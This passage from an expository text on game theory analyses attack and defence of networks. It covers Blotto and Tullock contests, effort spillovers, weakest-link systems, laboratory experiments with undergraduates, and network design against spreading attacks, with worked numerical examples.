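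The resistor rule doesn't apply with five nodes, because the cut sets overlap and no arrangement of series and parallel parts has the same cut sets. We can still bound the expected loss when the players have budgets. If the defender picks three consecutive nodes at random and gives all three the same force, uniform between 0 and 2X/3, it loses with probability at most 0.9Y/X. If the attacker strikes a random pair of nodes that aren't neighbours, with equal forces uniform between 0 and 4X/5, it can win with probability at least 0.625Y/X when X ≥ 1.25Y. The expected loss is therefore between 0.0625 and 0.09 when X = 10 and Y = 1, whereas an exposure of n/2 would imply 0.125.

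Majority contests have the same difficulty. A defender who needs to hold two of three battlefields faces three minimal cut sets, one for each pair, and every battlefield belongs to two of them. Paarporn and Marden report that researchers have found equilibrium strategies for majority objectives analytically only for three battlefields.

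## The view that links leave payoffs unchanged

In the models so far, a link carries damage from one battlefield to another or makes success on one depend on the other. Links can also carry effort, as when troops at one position support the next or advertising in one district reaches voters in the next district. Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou (2024), in *Interconnected Conflict*, prove that if such spillovers are the same for both sides, they do not change either side's expected payoff.

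In their model, each unit of effort on battlefield i also adds ρ_ij units at battlefield j, whichever player makes the effort. A player's effective effort at a battlefield is the effort they place there plus what spills over from their effort elsewhere. The Tullock rule, with an exponent r of at most 1, then turns the two players' effective efforts into their chances of winning the battlefield. Neither player has a budget limit, and each unit of effort costs the defender c_D and the attacker c_A.

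The battlefields' values add up to a total V, so the loss function is additive. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the cascade results, in which losing one battlefield damages another.

In equilibrium, neither player randomises, and

- the defender holds each battlefield with probability p = c_Aʳ/(c_Aʳ + c_Dʳ);
- each player spends rp(1 − p)V in total;
- the defender's payoff is pV − rp(1 − p)V, and the attacker's is (1 − p)V − rp(1 − p)V.

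None of these formulas contains ρ. The network affects only where the players place their effort.

### A ring and a star

Dziubiński and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a regular network and a star. In a regular network, every battlefield sends out and receives the same total spillover. In a star, effort spills over only from the centre. Suppose there are six battlefields worth 1 each, r = 1, and each unit of effort costs the defender 1 and the attacker 2. A ring in which each battlefield supports its two neighbours equally is a regular network.

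| Network | Defender's effort at the centre | Defender's effort on each other battlefield | Defender's total effort | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Ring | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Star, spillover of 0.1 to each outer battlefield | 0.44 | 0.18 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Star, spillover of 1/6 or more | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 |

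In the first two rows, any battlefield can count as the centre. The attacker always places half as much effort as the defender on each battlefield, but each unit of effort costs the attacker twice as much, so both players spend 1.33.

In the star, effort at the centre also helps on the outer battlefields, so both players move effort there. Once the spillover reaches 1/6, they put all their effort at the centre and contest the outer battlefields only through spillover. As in the earlier substation example, both players move effort to the same place, so the defender still has twice the attacker's effective effort on every battlefield and still wins each with probability 2/3.

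### Why the network cancels

If the attacker copies the defender's allocation at half the size, the attacker's effective effort is also half the defender's at every battlefield, whatever the network, because spillovers are proportional to effort. The Tullock rule depends only on this ratio, so the network doesn't affect either player's chance of winning.

We still need to check that neither player would change its allocation. An extra unit of effective effort at battlefield j raises a player's chance of winning there by rp(1 − p)/y_j, where y_j is that player's effective effort at j. The term p(1 − p) is the same for both players, but the attacker's y_j is half the defender's. An extra unit of effort is therefore worth twice as much to the attacker as to the defender, wherever they place it and wherever it spills over. It also costs the attacker twice as much, so if the defender has no reason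 to move effort, neither does the attacker.

A similar argument explains each player's total spending. If a player raises all its efforts by 1 per cent, its effective efforts also rise by 1 per cent, whatever the network. Its expected winnings rise by about 1 per cent of rp(1 − p)V, and its costs rise by 1 per cent of its spending. The two increases must be equal in equilibrium, so each player spends rp(1 − p)V.

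A shared network that makes everyone's effort more effective therefore saves neither side any money. On a ring where half of each unit of effort reaches each neighbour, both players have twice as much effective effort as without links, but they spend the same amount.

### Which contest rules the theorem covers

Dziubiński and colleagues extend the result on payoffs to other contest success functions under three conditions. The function must be homogeneous of degree zero, meaning that multiplying both players' efforts by the same number leaves their chances of winning unchanged. Ties must be impossible, so the two players' chances always add up to 1. And the game must have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. For these other functions, the results on total spending and the chance of winning each battlefield also require both players to place some effort on every battlefield.

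Their example of a rule that fails the first condition gives each side some free strength b at every battlefield, such as a garrison that is already there. The defender's chance of holding a battlefield is then (y_D + b)/(y_D + y_A + 2b), where y_D and y_A are the effective efforts. Suppose there are two battlefields worth 1 each, with unit costs and b = 0.1. Without links, each player spends 0.3 and gets 0.7. If a quarter of the effort on one battlefield spills over to the other, each spends 0.325 and gets 0.675, so the shared link makes both slightly worse off. Free strength replaces effort they would otherwise have to buy, and it saves them less when spillovers lower the cost of effective effort.

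### Shared spillovers with budgets

Most of the results in earlier sections use budgets instead of costs, but under the Tullock rule the same argument holds. If the defender has budget X, the other player has budget Y, and both divide their budgets in the same proportions, their effective efforts have the ratio X to Y on every battlefield. When r = 1, the defender keeps X/(X + Y) of the value, as it does without links.

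The theorem doesn't apply under the auction rule because the players have to randomise. In *Effort Decisions in Contests with Shared Attributes*, He, Zhang and Zhang (2025) study equally able contestants whose effort on one skill can count in two contests, each won by the highest score. When the most efficient way to improve in one contest also helps in the other, the contestants randomise only how much effort to make and always divide it among skills in the same proportions.

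We use the same kind of strategy to derive here that shared spillovers leave payoffs unchanged in the General Lotto game. Let the total value be 1, and set ρ_ii = 1 so that effort counts fully where a player places it. Suppose a player divides one unit of effort into shares x_i, which produce effective efforts z_j. The strategy uses the shares that maximise Σ v_j log z_j, where v_j is the value of battlefield j.

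Extra effort on battlefield i raises this sum at the rate Σ_j ρ_ij v_j/z_j. The average of these rates, weighted by the shares x_i, is Σ_j v_j z_j/z_j = 1. No rate can exceed 1, because the player could then increase the sum by moving effort to that battlefield.

The defender draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and puts 2Xux_i on each battlefield i, which uses X on average. An attacker with effective effort y_j wins battlefield j with probability at most y_j/(2Xz_j). We multiply this bound by v_j and add over the battlefields. Because no rate exceeds 1, each unit of the attacker's effort adds at most 1/(2X) to the attacker's payoff, so the attacker gets at most Y/(2X).

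If X ≥ Y, the attacker uses the defender's strategy with probability Y/X and otherwise does nothing. By the same calculation, the defender saves at most half of the value under attack, so the attacker gets at least Y/(2X), which is the payoff without links. If Y > X, the roles reverse.

With hard budgets, however, a shared link can change payoffs a lot under the auction rule. In the earlier example of three equal battlefields with budgets of 10 and 5, the attacker wins 2/9 of the value. If all effort counts fully on every battlefield for both players, the attacker can no longer concentrate its force. The defender always has 10 on each battlefield against the attacker's 5, so the attacker wins nothing. In the Lotto game the attacker still wins a quarter of the value, because its total force can sometimes exceed the defender's.

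### When only one side has the link

The cancellation depends on both players having the same network. To see what happens without it, suppose there are two battlefields worth 1 each, effort costs 1 per unit, and r = 1. The attacker's effort a counts fully on both battlefields, but the defender has to place separate efforts d₁ and d₂. Their payoffs are

- attacker: a/(a + d₁) + a/(a + d₂) − a;
- defender: d₁/(a + d₁) + d₂/(a + d₂) − d₁ − d₂.

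In equilibrium, an extra unit of effort must be worth exactly what it costs. This gives the first-order conditions

- attacker: d₁/(a + d₁)² + d₂/(a + d₂)² = 1;
- defender: a/(a + d₁)² = 1 and a/(a + d₂)² = 1.

The defender's conditions imply that d₁ and d₂ are equal. If we call both d, then (a + d)² = a, and the attacker's condition becomes (a + d)² = 2d. So a = 2d, which gives d = 2/9 and a = 4/9.

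| Whose effort counts on both battlefields | Attacker's spending | Defender's spending | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The attacker's only | 4/9 | 4/9 | 8/9 | 2/9 |
| Both players' | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The attacker now wins each battlefield with probability 2/3 and spends less than before. If the defender acquires the same link, both payoffs return to 1/2. The link is therefore worth 5/18 to a defender whose opponent already has it and 7/18 to one whose opponent does not. Neither side gains if both acquire it.

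One-sided spillovers also change payoffs in the Lotto game. Suppose there are n equal battlefields and only the attacker's effort counts fully on all of them. Let X be the defender's budget and Y the attacker's. If X ≥ nY, the defender can limit the expected loss to nY/(2X) by drawing an amount for each battlefield uniformly between 0 and 2X/n. The attacker can achieve this loss by striking with probability nY/X, using a force drawn from the same range. With four battlefields and budgets of 10 for the defender and 1 for the attacker, the defender keeps 0.8 of the value, compared with 0.95 without spillovers. A weakest-link defender, who loses everything after a single breach, gets the same payoff, although with spillovers the losses add up across battlefields.

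*Interconnected Contests* (2025), a follow-up to the invariance theorem by the same researchers, builds this asymmetry into the model. Each player has its own spillover network, and invariance is the special case in which the two networks are the same. A player's network determines how much effort it needs to produce a unit of effective effort at each battlefield. In the example above, the attacker needs 1 unit of effort to produce a unit of effective effort on both battlefields, or 1/2 for each, while the defender needs 1 for each. When r = 1, the ratio of the players' chances of winning a battlefield is the inverse of the ratio of these amounts, so the attacker is twice as likely to win as the defender.

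The number of links matters less than how far effort can reach from the best position. Dziubiński and colleagues compare a player whose network is a star with one whose network is a ring. In both networks, every link passes on effort in full in both directions. With seven battlefields, the star has six links and the ring has seven, but a unit of effort at the centre of the star counts on all seven battlefields, while a unit on the ring counts on only three. The player with the star wins each battlefield with probability 0.7 and gets a payoff of 3.43, while its opponent gets 0.63. With n battlefields, the ratio of the payoffs is n²/9, so the advantage grows without limit as n increases. If both had the star or both had the ring, their payoffs would be equal.

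Links can also make up for a higher cost of effort. In the earlier example with six battlefields, the attacker pays twice as much per unit as the defender. If a fifth of the attacker's effort on each battlefield also counts on each of the other five, each unit produces twice as much effective effort in total. The two sides are then equally strong, and each gets 1.5. Without the links, the defender gets 2.67 and the attacker gets 0.67.

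The 2025 paper also covers the case where players choose their own links, which cost nothing but cannot pass on more than the full effort. Both players then make all their effort count on every battlefield, and their payoffs are again the same as without links. So a lasting advantage from effort spillovers requires something, such as cost or geography, that stops the other side from building the same network.

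### Networks of rivals

Payoffs also depend on the network in models where the nodes are players. In *Conflict Networks*, rivals invest in weapons to attack their neighbours, and total investment depends on who is fighting whom. In some networks, settling one conflict peacefully can increase total investment.

*Networks in Conflict* (König, Rohner and colleagues, 2017) models armed groups that compete for shares of a single prize. A group's strength is its own effort plus a fraction β of each ally's effort, minus a fraction γ of each enemy's. Suppose three groups compete for a prize worth 1, and each group's payoff is its share of the prize minus its effort. Without links, each group gets 0.111. If two of them are allies, with β = 0.1, they get 0.133 each, and the third group's payoff rises to 0.126 because the allies put in less effort. If the two are enemies instead, with γ = 0.1, they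 get 0.081 each and the third group gets 0.096.

The cancellation fails here because effort spills over from one player to another. Allies still compete for the prize, so part of the benefit of each ally's effort goes to a rival, which reduces the incentive to fight. König and colleagues show that even when every group has the same number of allies and the same number of enemies, total fighting falls with the number of alliances and rises with the number of enmities.

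They estimate the two spillovers from clashes involving 80 armed groups in the Second Congo War and its aftermath, from 1998 to 2010. Since groups may fight more because their allies or enemies do, they use variation in rainfall in the other groups' territories to isolate the effect of those groups' fighting. They find that β and γ are both about 0.1. In their simulations, removing all foreign groups reduces fighting by 27 per cent if alliances and enmities stay fixed, and by 41 per cent if the remaining groups can form new ones.

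## Whether the attacker strikes one target or many

Under the auction rule, the attacker of a weakest-link system strikes a single target chosen at random. The exact results for cascades and cut sets also rely on the attacker not combining overlapping strikes. But under the Tullock rule, an attacker who needs only one breach may contest every target. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies this case for a defender with n fronts.

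As in the connectivity game, the players have no budgets, each unit of force costs 1, and the prizes are v_D for the defender and v_A for the attacker. The lottery form of the Tullock rule (r = 1) determines who wins each target, with an independent draw for each.

### The equilibrium under the Tullock rule

Suppose the attacker sends a force a to each target and the defender sends d. Each target holds with probability p = d/(a + d), so the system survives with probability pⁿ. In equilibrium, an extra unit of force at any target must be worth exactly what it costs:

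- attacker: pⁿ⁻¹ × d/(a + d)² × v_A = 1;
- defender: pⁿ⁻¹ × a/(a + d)² × v_D = 1.

The factor pⁿ⁻¹ appears because the result at one target matters only if all the others hold. Dividing one condition by the other gives a/d = v_A/v_D, so p = v_D/(v_A + v_D). The forces are then a = pⁿ(1 − p)v_A and d = pⁿ(1 − p)v_D, and the payoffs are

- defender: pⁿv_D(1 − n(1 − p));
- attacker: v_A(1 − pⁿ(1 + n(1 − p))).

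If v_D < (n − 1)v_A, always defending would give the defender a negative payoff, so it guards every target equally with probability v_D/((n − 1)v_A) and otherwise leaves them all empty. Its expected payoff is then 0. The attacker still contests every target. When the defender does fight, it holds each target with probability p = (n − 1)/n. The attacker's expected payoff is v_A − 2pⁿv_D/(n − 1). Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, prove that there is no other equilibrium.

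Clark and Konrad show that even a defender with an advantage at each front gets nothing if there are enough fronts. If one unit of defence counts as much as γ units of attack, the same calculation gives the defender a payoff of zero once the number of fronts, n, reaches 1 + γv_D/v_A. With prizes of v_D = 200 for the defender and v_A = 40 for the attacker, this happens at six fronts without an advantage (γ = 1) and at eleven if γ = 2.

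### The same prizes under both rules

Under the auction rule, setting the exposure to n in the earlier formula gives payoffs of v_D − nv_A for the defender and v_A − v_D/n for the attacker, or 0 where these are negative. The table compares the rules when there are four targets and the defender's prize is 200.

| Attacker's prize | Rule | Chance of a breach | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
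|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Auction | 0.40 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 40 | Tullock | 0.52 | 32.2 | 7.8 |
| 50 | Auction | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | Tullock | 0.59 | 16.4 | 13.1 |
| 80 | Auction | 0.69 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 80 | Tullock | 0.74 | 0 | 37.8 |

With four targets, the attacker does better under the Tullock rule than under the auction rule, whatever the prizes. The defender does worse under the Tullock rule when the attacker's prize is below about 44, but better when it is between 44 and 67. With a prize of 50, both sides gain from the Tullock rule's noise because they spend less, a combined 82 compared with 125 under the auction rule.

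The two rules lead to opposite attacks, but weakest links raise the expected loss under both. Under the Tullock rule with hard budgets, both players spread their force evenly and the system survives with probability (X/(X + Y))ⁿ. With n = 4, X = 10 and Y = 1, the expected loss is 0.317, about 3.5 times the 0.091 expected if the targets were independent. In the Lotto game, the factor is 4.

### Why noise can make a second attack worthwhile

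Under the lottery form of the Tullock rule, returns to force diminish from the first unit. If the defender has d on each target, a small attack of y on an untouched target succeeds with probability about y/d. The same y adds less at a target already under attack. For example, an attacker with total force 0.8d breaches the system with probability 0.44 by sending it all to one target, but 0.52 by dividing it equally among four.

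Against a strong defender under the auction rule, returns don't diminish until the attacking force reaches the defender's largest draw. The attacker therefore gains nothing by spreading out and may waste force on overlapping strikes, as in the earlier examples.

Whether the attacker strikes one target or many therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish at each target and how often two strikes succeed together. Changing either factor can reverse Clark and Konrad's result.

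Suppose r = 2, so that an attacking force y beats a defending force d with probability y²/(y² + d²). A force much smaller than d then has little chance of winning. Against a defender known to have d on every target, the attacker does best to strike only one unless its total force exceeds about 2.8d. If r is 1 or less, the attacker always does best to spread its force equally across the targets. Kovenock and Roberson consider the auction rule relevant whenever r is above 2, because a single contest then has an equilibrium with the same payoffs as under the auction rule, but this may not hold for several linked targets.

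Now suppose r = 1 but the same luck applies at every target, perhaps because all the targets run software with the same possible flaw. If the largest attack fails, every smaller one fails too, so the attacker should strike only one target. In equilibrium, the attacker picks it at random, and the defender holds the system with probability p = v_D/(v_D + nv_A). The payoffs are p²v_D for the defender and (1 − p)²v_A for the attacker. With four targets and prizes of 200 and 40, the defender gets 61.7, almost twice its payoff when luck is independent, while the attacker gets 7.9, about the same as before. In Clark and Konrad's model, noise therefore leads to attacks on every target only because the attacker has a separate chance at each one.

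### A laboratory test

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both predictions with 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. Half played under the auction rule and half under the Tullock rule with r = 1. There were four targets, and the defender's prize was 200 tokens. Each subject played 20 rounds with an attacker's prize of 40 tokens and 20 with a prize of 80, in an order that varied between sessions. Subjects switched roles after ten rounds at each prize and faced a random opponent in every round. They could spend up to the value of their own prize, and they lost whatever they spent.

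The experimenters paid each subject for four of the 40 rounds, at 26 tokens to the dollar, plus a fee of $20. Subjects earned $25 on average.

| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker's force per target: predicted, actual | Defender's force per target: predicted, actual | Chance of a breach: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock, 40 | 3.2, 4.4 | 16.1, 19.4 | 0.52, 0.51 |
| Tullock, 80 | 5.3, 7.8 | 13.1, 19.3 | 0.74, 0.68 |
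| Auction, 40 | 4.0, 4.4 | 20.0, 24.4 | 0.40, 0.33 |
| Auction, 80 | 6.3, 7.7 | 15.6, 15.8 | 0.69, 0.68 |

Subjects spent more than predicted in every case, as they usually do in contest experiments. Under the Tullock rule, the excess ranged from a fifth to almost a half. Raising the attacker's prize increased attacking force and breaches under both rules, as predicted. It should also have reduced defenders' spending, but under the Tullock rule they spent as much as before. With an attacker's prize of 80, defenders lost an average of 14.1 tokens per round, although they would have lost nothing if they had left every target undefended.

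The number of targets that attackers struck fits the theory for only one of the rules:

| Rule and attacker's prize | No target | One target | Two or three | All four | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock, 40 | 10% | 44% | 22% | 24% | Always all four |
| Tullock, 80 | 5% | 46% | 17% | 32% | Always all four |
| Auction, 40 | 28% | 61% | 5% | 6% | One 80% of the time, otherwise none |
| Auction, 80 | 11% | 70% | 7% | 12% | Always one |

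Kovenock and Roberson's 2015 paper on connectivity summarises these results differently, reporting that attackers struck a single target more than 80 per cent of the time under the auction rule and almost 45 per cent of the time under the Tullock rule. These figures come from a working paper by Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010). They measure different things, because the auction figure includes rounds with no attack, while the Tullock figure counts only rounds in which exactly one target was attacked.

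Averaged over the two prizes, the figures are about 66 and 45 per cent if we count exactly one target in both cases, and 85 and 53 per cent if we count at most one. The 2015 figure of less than 30 per cent for attacks on all four targets under the Tullock rule is correct as an average, but the share was 32 per cent with the higher prize.

The figures also depend on what counts as an attack. Kovenock and colleagues treat less than one token as zero when describing how subjects distributed their force, and the frequencies in the table match this convention. They chose it because attackers lose ties and so might put a tiny amount on a target just to avoid a tie. If any positive amount counts as an attack, attackers under the auction rule struck an average of 1.6 targets with the lower prize and 2 with the higher one. Small extra attacks were therefore common, although most of the force went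 to one target.

### Why subjects concentrated their attacks

Kovenock and colleagues suggest that subjects under the Tullock rule followed a simple heuristic of attacking one target because one breach is enough to win. Mago and Sheremeta (2017), in *Multi‐battle Contests*, found a similar habit in best-of-three contests under the auction rule. Theory predicted bids in all three battles, but subjects often bid in only two, the number they needed to win.

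The heuristic costs the attacker little. If the defender plays its equilibrium strategy and the attacker's prize is 40, we calculate that the best attack on a single target earns 5.4 tokens, compared with 7.8 for the best attack on all four. The difference is worth about ten cents, and since the experimenters paid for only one round in ten, a subject lost about one cent per round on average by attacking a single target.

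The actual results show a similar difference. Kovenock and colleagues matched each attack against randomly chosen defences from the same treatment and left out attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount. With the lower prize, attacks on one target earned 3.8 tokens on average and attacks on all four earned 6.7. With the higher prize, they earned 23.4 and 29.5. But when the heavy spenders, who often attacked all four targets, were included, the advantage of attacking all four almost disappeared.

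Under the Tullock rule with r = 1, an extra unit on an untouched target raises the chance of winning it at a rate of 1/d, where d is the defender's allocation there. This is about 6 percentage points per token in equilibrium, so an attacker loses little by leaving a target alone. In the 2010 version, the researchers mistakenly take this marginal gain to be infinite, and therefore doubt that random mistakes could explain the concentration. Random mistakes would still not explain why attackers chose exactly one target about twice as often as two or three, a pattern the heuristic fits better.

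It also makes the success of the auction theory harder to interpret, since an attacker who follows the heuristic will often do what the theory predicts without working out an equilibrium. The defenders' behaviour is better evidence. With an attacker's prize of 80, the theory predicts that they will cover all four targets 62.5 per cent of the time and none the rest of the time. They covered all four 62 per cent of the time and none 30 per cent of the time. If they had decided separately for each target, leaving it empty with the predicted probability, they would have covered all four only 15 per cent of the time. Defenders apparently understood that defending only some of the targets was of little use.

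### Experiments on richer networks

Some later experiments have linked targets in more complex ways. The closest of these to the path-defence problem is *An experimental investigation of simultaneous multi-battle contests with strategic complementarities* (Deck, Sarangi and Wiser, 2017), which used Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides. A Tullock contest decided who won each region of the board, and the combination of regions a player won decided the game. When there were only a few regions, average behaviour largely matched the theory.

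Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021), in *Network defense and behavioral biases*, asked subjects to protect a critical node by spreading a budget over the links that led to it. A computerised attacker saw the defence and took the weakest path. In one network, two paths shared one link, and each had two more links of its own. A unit spent on the shared link protects both paths, so with the stopping probabilities in the paper's worked example, a defender should put the whole budget of 24 units there.

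By our calculation, this stops the attack 73 per cent of the time, while dividing the budget equally among the five links stops it only 55 per cent. Woods and colleagues found that subjects tended to spread their budgets too evenly, and that some preferred to stop the attacker early or late on the path even when position made no difference. So people may defend a network badly even when they can see all its links. Because the attacker was a computer, the experiment does not show how human attackers would choose their targets.

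Woods and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by McBride and Hewitt in which the attacker could see only part of a network and had to choose one node to remove. Subjects were unsure about the links but did not compete with a defender over each node. None of these experiments tests whether a defender gains when a human attacker misjudges the links.

The cascade results also remain untested. In the four-target experiment, one breach ended the game, so attackers never had to weigh a hub against the nodes that depended on it. An experiment with a hub and three leaves could show whether attackers follow the theory or the heuristic. Under the auction rule, an attacker facing a much stronger defender should sometimes strike the hub and sometimes the leaves, but never both at once. Since every captured leaf adds to the damage, subjects could no longer reason that one breach is enough.

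## Whether the attacker sees the defence and spreads from captured nodes

In most of the games so far, both sides choose at the same time and fight once at each target. But an operator often has to install its defences in advance, so an attacker can inspect them before striking, and an attacker who captures one computer can use it to break into the next.

### What the attacker gains by looking

In the opening example of three battlefields, the defender's loss rose from 2/9 to at least 1/3 of the value when the attacker could foresee a fixed allocation. The attacker gains from knowing which allocation the defender drew, but not from knowing only the probabilities used to draw it.

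In the General Lotto game on the cascades with subadditive losses, suppose X ≥ nY and the defender displays a fixed force of w_iX/Φ on each node i, which is the average it would place there if it randomised. The attacker needs only slightly more than this to capture node i. Each unit of attacking force therefore causes a loss of at most Φ/X, and the attacker can get as close as it likes to this rate by saving its budget for occasional attacks on a single node. The expected loss is ΦY/X, twice what it would be if the defence were random and hidden.

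The factor of two doesn't depend on the links. In the earlier hub example, the expected loss doubles from 0.0875 to 0.175. It also doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4, in the system where any failure brings down all four nodes. The fixed allocations on the ring in the edge-defence game had about the same disadvantage.

Under the lottery form of the Tullock rule, a defender of independent battlefields loses nothing by moving first, because it does not need to randomise.

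A visible defence can also deter an attack. In the connectivity game, players have no fixed budgets, but the force they use is subtracted from their payoffs. A weakest-link defender can openly place a force of v_A on every node. Any successful attack would then take more force than the prize is worth to the attacker, so the attacker stays away. The defender gets v_D − nv_A, the same as in the equilibrium with simultaneous moves.

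This changes when the network has spare parts. To deter an attack on a cut set, the defender must display a total force of v_A within it, however many nodes it contains, because an attacker can take the unguarded ones with almost no force. A hidden defence takes less force because the attacker doesn't know which node to overpower. The payoffs for the earlier sensor network, with v_D = 3 and v_A = 1, are as follows.

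| Network | Defender's payoff, hidden defence | Defender's payoff, visible defence |
|---|---|---|
| One gateway, two relays | 1.5 | 1 |
| Two gateways, two relays | 2 | 1 |
| Two gateways, three relays | 2.17 | 1 |

So under the auction rule, a spare is useful only if the attacker can't see which nodes the defender is guarding. This result depends on the attacker being able to capture unguarded nodes without using any resources.

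### Perfect protection in plain view

In *How do you defend a network?*, Dziubiński and Goyal (2017) assume instead that the attacker pays c_A for every node it attacks. The defender moves first and pays c_D for every node it protects. A protected node always survives, and an unprotected node falls if attacked.

The network's value is the sum of the values of its connected parts. A part with x nodes is worth f(x), where f rises faster as x grows. If f(x) = x², four connected nodes are worth 16, but four isolated nodes are worth only 4. Splitting a network therefore does much more damage than removing nodes from its periphery.

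Dziubiński and Goyal work through a star with a centre and three outer nodes. With this value function and c_D = 3.5, the outcomes are as follows.

| Attacker's cost per node | Nodes protected | Nodes destroyed | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All four | None | 2 |
| 4 | None | Centre | 3 |
| 6 | Centre | One outer node | 5.5 |
| 10 | Centre | None | 12.5 |
| 14 | None | None | 16 |

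In the second row, surprisingly, the defender does better by leaving the centre open. The attacker then takes it and stops, because the three isolated nodes that remain aren't worth attacking. If the defender protected the centre, the attacker would destroy two outer nodes, leaving a pair worth 4, and the defender would keep only 0.5 after subtracting the cost of protection. Dziubiński and Goyal call leaving the centre open a queen sacrifice.

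Some networks are well suited to having no protection. In a windmill graph, a single critical node joins several groups, and the nodes within each group are all linked to one another. Suppose 13 nodes form a windmill with four groups of three, f(x) = x² and c_A = 6. If the defender protects nothing, the attacker removes the critical node and leaves four groups, together worth 36. In an unprotected complete network, the attacker would keep removing nodes until only three remained, worth 9. By our calculation, the unprotected windmill also beats full protection of any connected network if protection costs more than about 10.2 per node. Losing the critical node limits further damage here, although it would be the obvious node to guard in the connectivity game.

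When the attacker gains too little from shrinking the network to justify an attack, it either splits the network or does nothing. It targets sets of nodes whose removal breaks the network into more pieces than removing only some of those nodes would. The defender chooses which of these sets to block and protects the fewest nodes needed to block them. Guarding one node is enough to block a set, as in Kovenock and Roberson's game, but here the defender doesn't choose that node at random.

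An extra link can hurt the defender when the attacker sees the defence. In an example with 12 nodes, worth 144 when connected, Dziubiński and Goyal find that the defender protects one node and lets the attacker remove another, which cuts off a single node and reduces the network's value to 101. If a new link bypasses the removed node, the attacker must remove two nodes to split the network, which would reduce its value to 82.

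If c_A = 25 and c_D = 50, this larger attack is still profitable, because it costs 50 and destroys 62. The defender therefore protects both nodes and keeps the whole network, but its payoff falls from 51 to 44. The payoff falls because the link has removed a smaller attack whose damage the defender was willing to accept. This couldn't happen in the connectivity game, where the defender lost everything if the network split at all. With every possible link in place, the attacker would not attack, and the defender would keep all 144 without protecting anything.

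### Building a network to be attacked

The earlier *Network Design and Defence* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2012) also lets the defender build the network. The attacker sees the network and its defences, then can remove up to k unprotected nodes. In the benchmark case, the network is worth 1 if the surviving nodes remain connected and 0 otherwise.

The defender then has three sensible choices: build a star and protect the centre, leave all nodes unprotected but build enough links to survive the loss of any k of them, or build nothing. With six nodes and k = 2, the star needs five links and one protected node, while the unprotected network needs nine links. The star is cheaper if protecting a node costs less than four links. When protection can fail, however, the defender may want to protect several nodes and connect each of them to all the others.

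A star looks less attractive if direct connections are valuable in themselves. In *Secure and efficient networks* (Stupak, 2023), each node is worth its number of links. The attacker sees the network but not which nodes the defender is protecting, and attacks one node. Stupak finds that the protected star is the most secure connected network but usually not the most profitable.

With nine nodes and a defender who can protect one of them, we calculate an expected loss of 0.98 on a star and 7.1 on a complete network. But the star's nodes are worth only 16 in total, compared with 72 for the complete network. The star gives the defender a higher payoff than the complete network only if each link costs more than about 1.8.

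In the same example, the value of secrecy depends on the network's layout. If the attacker could see which node the defender was protecting, the loss would rise from 7.1 to 8 on the complete network but only from 0.98 to 1 on the star, where the attacker already expects the defender to protect the centre.

### When a captured node becomes a base

Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, defence, and contagion in networks*, study attacks that spread, such as computer worms. The defender first designs a network of n nodes and divides X units of defence among them. The attacker sees both decisions, then chooses where to place Y units of attack and how they will move after capturing a node.

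An undefended node falls at once, and so does every node the attacker can reach from it without passing through a defended node. At a defended node, the Tullock rule decides the fight. The loser's units at that node are destroyed, and the winner keeps all its units. If the attacker wins, its units can then move to a neighbouring node, and the fighting continues until one side has no units left or there is nothing more to attack. The defender's payoff again depends on the sizes of the surviving connected parts, through a convex function f.

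Suppose the defender builds a star and puts all its units on the hub. The attacker's best plan is to capture Y outer nodes, one with each unit, and then attack the hub with all Y units together. If the hub falls, the rest of the network falls too. The defender's expected payoff is therefore

- f(n − Y) × Xʳ/(Xʳ + Yʳ).

With n = 12, X = Y = 4 and f(x) = x², the hub survives half the time, leaving eight nodes, so the defender gets 32 on average. If the attacker could not spread from captured nodes, it would have to choose between the hub and the outer nodes. By our calculation, it would do best to take four outer nodes, and the defender would get 64. Spreading halves the defender's payoff because the attacker can use every unit twice.

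### Why one hub beats two

*Conflict and Networks* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier, 2015) compares this star with a network of two linked hubs. Each hub has two defending units and five outer nodes. The attacker captures two outer nodes around each hub, then attacks each hub with two units.

Both hubs survive with probability 1/4, which leaves eight connected nodes, and both fall with probability 1/4. Otherwise one falls, and the two units that captured it attack the other, which survives half the time. This gives the following outcomes:

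- eight nodes survive with probability 1/4;
- four nodes survive with probability 1/4;
- nothing survives with probability 1/2.

With f(x) = x², the defender gets 64/4 + 16/4 = 20, compared with 32 on the star. The second hub lowers the defender's payoff partly because the attacker gets another chance after a partial victory. Even without that chance, a defender who values large connected parts would do worse with two hubs that can fall separately than with hubs that survive or fall together.

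The general argument extends this attack to any number of hubs. If Y/X is a whole number, the attacker can send Y/X units against every unit of defence, so each hub faces the same odds as the hub of the star. This is why Goyal and Vigier's theorem requires Y/X to be a whole number. Under that condition, the star with all its defence on the hub is the unique best design among connected networks if n is large enough and losing a single node removes at least some fixed share of the value however large the network is, as when f(x) = 2ˣ − 1. If that share shrinks to zero as the network grows, as when f(x) = x², the star's payoff gets arbitrarily close to the best possible for a connected network. Both results hold for every positive exponent r in the Tullock rule.

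Goyal and Vigier also show that designs with several hubs or separate components can be optimal under other conditions. We can see why from two examples with a large network and f(x) = x².

When X = 2, Y = 1 and r = 1/4, luck matters so much that a second defending unit on the same hub adds little. The defender keeps an average of 54 per cent of the network's value with a star and 56 per cent with two linked hubs holding one unit each, because the single attacking unit must win two even fights to capture both hubs and everything attached to them.

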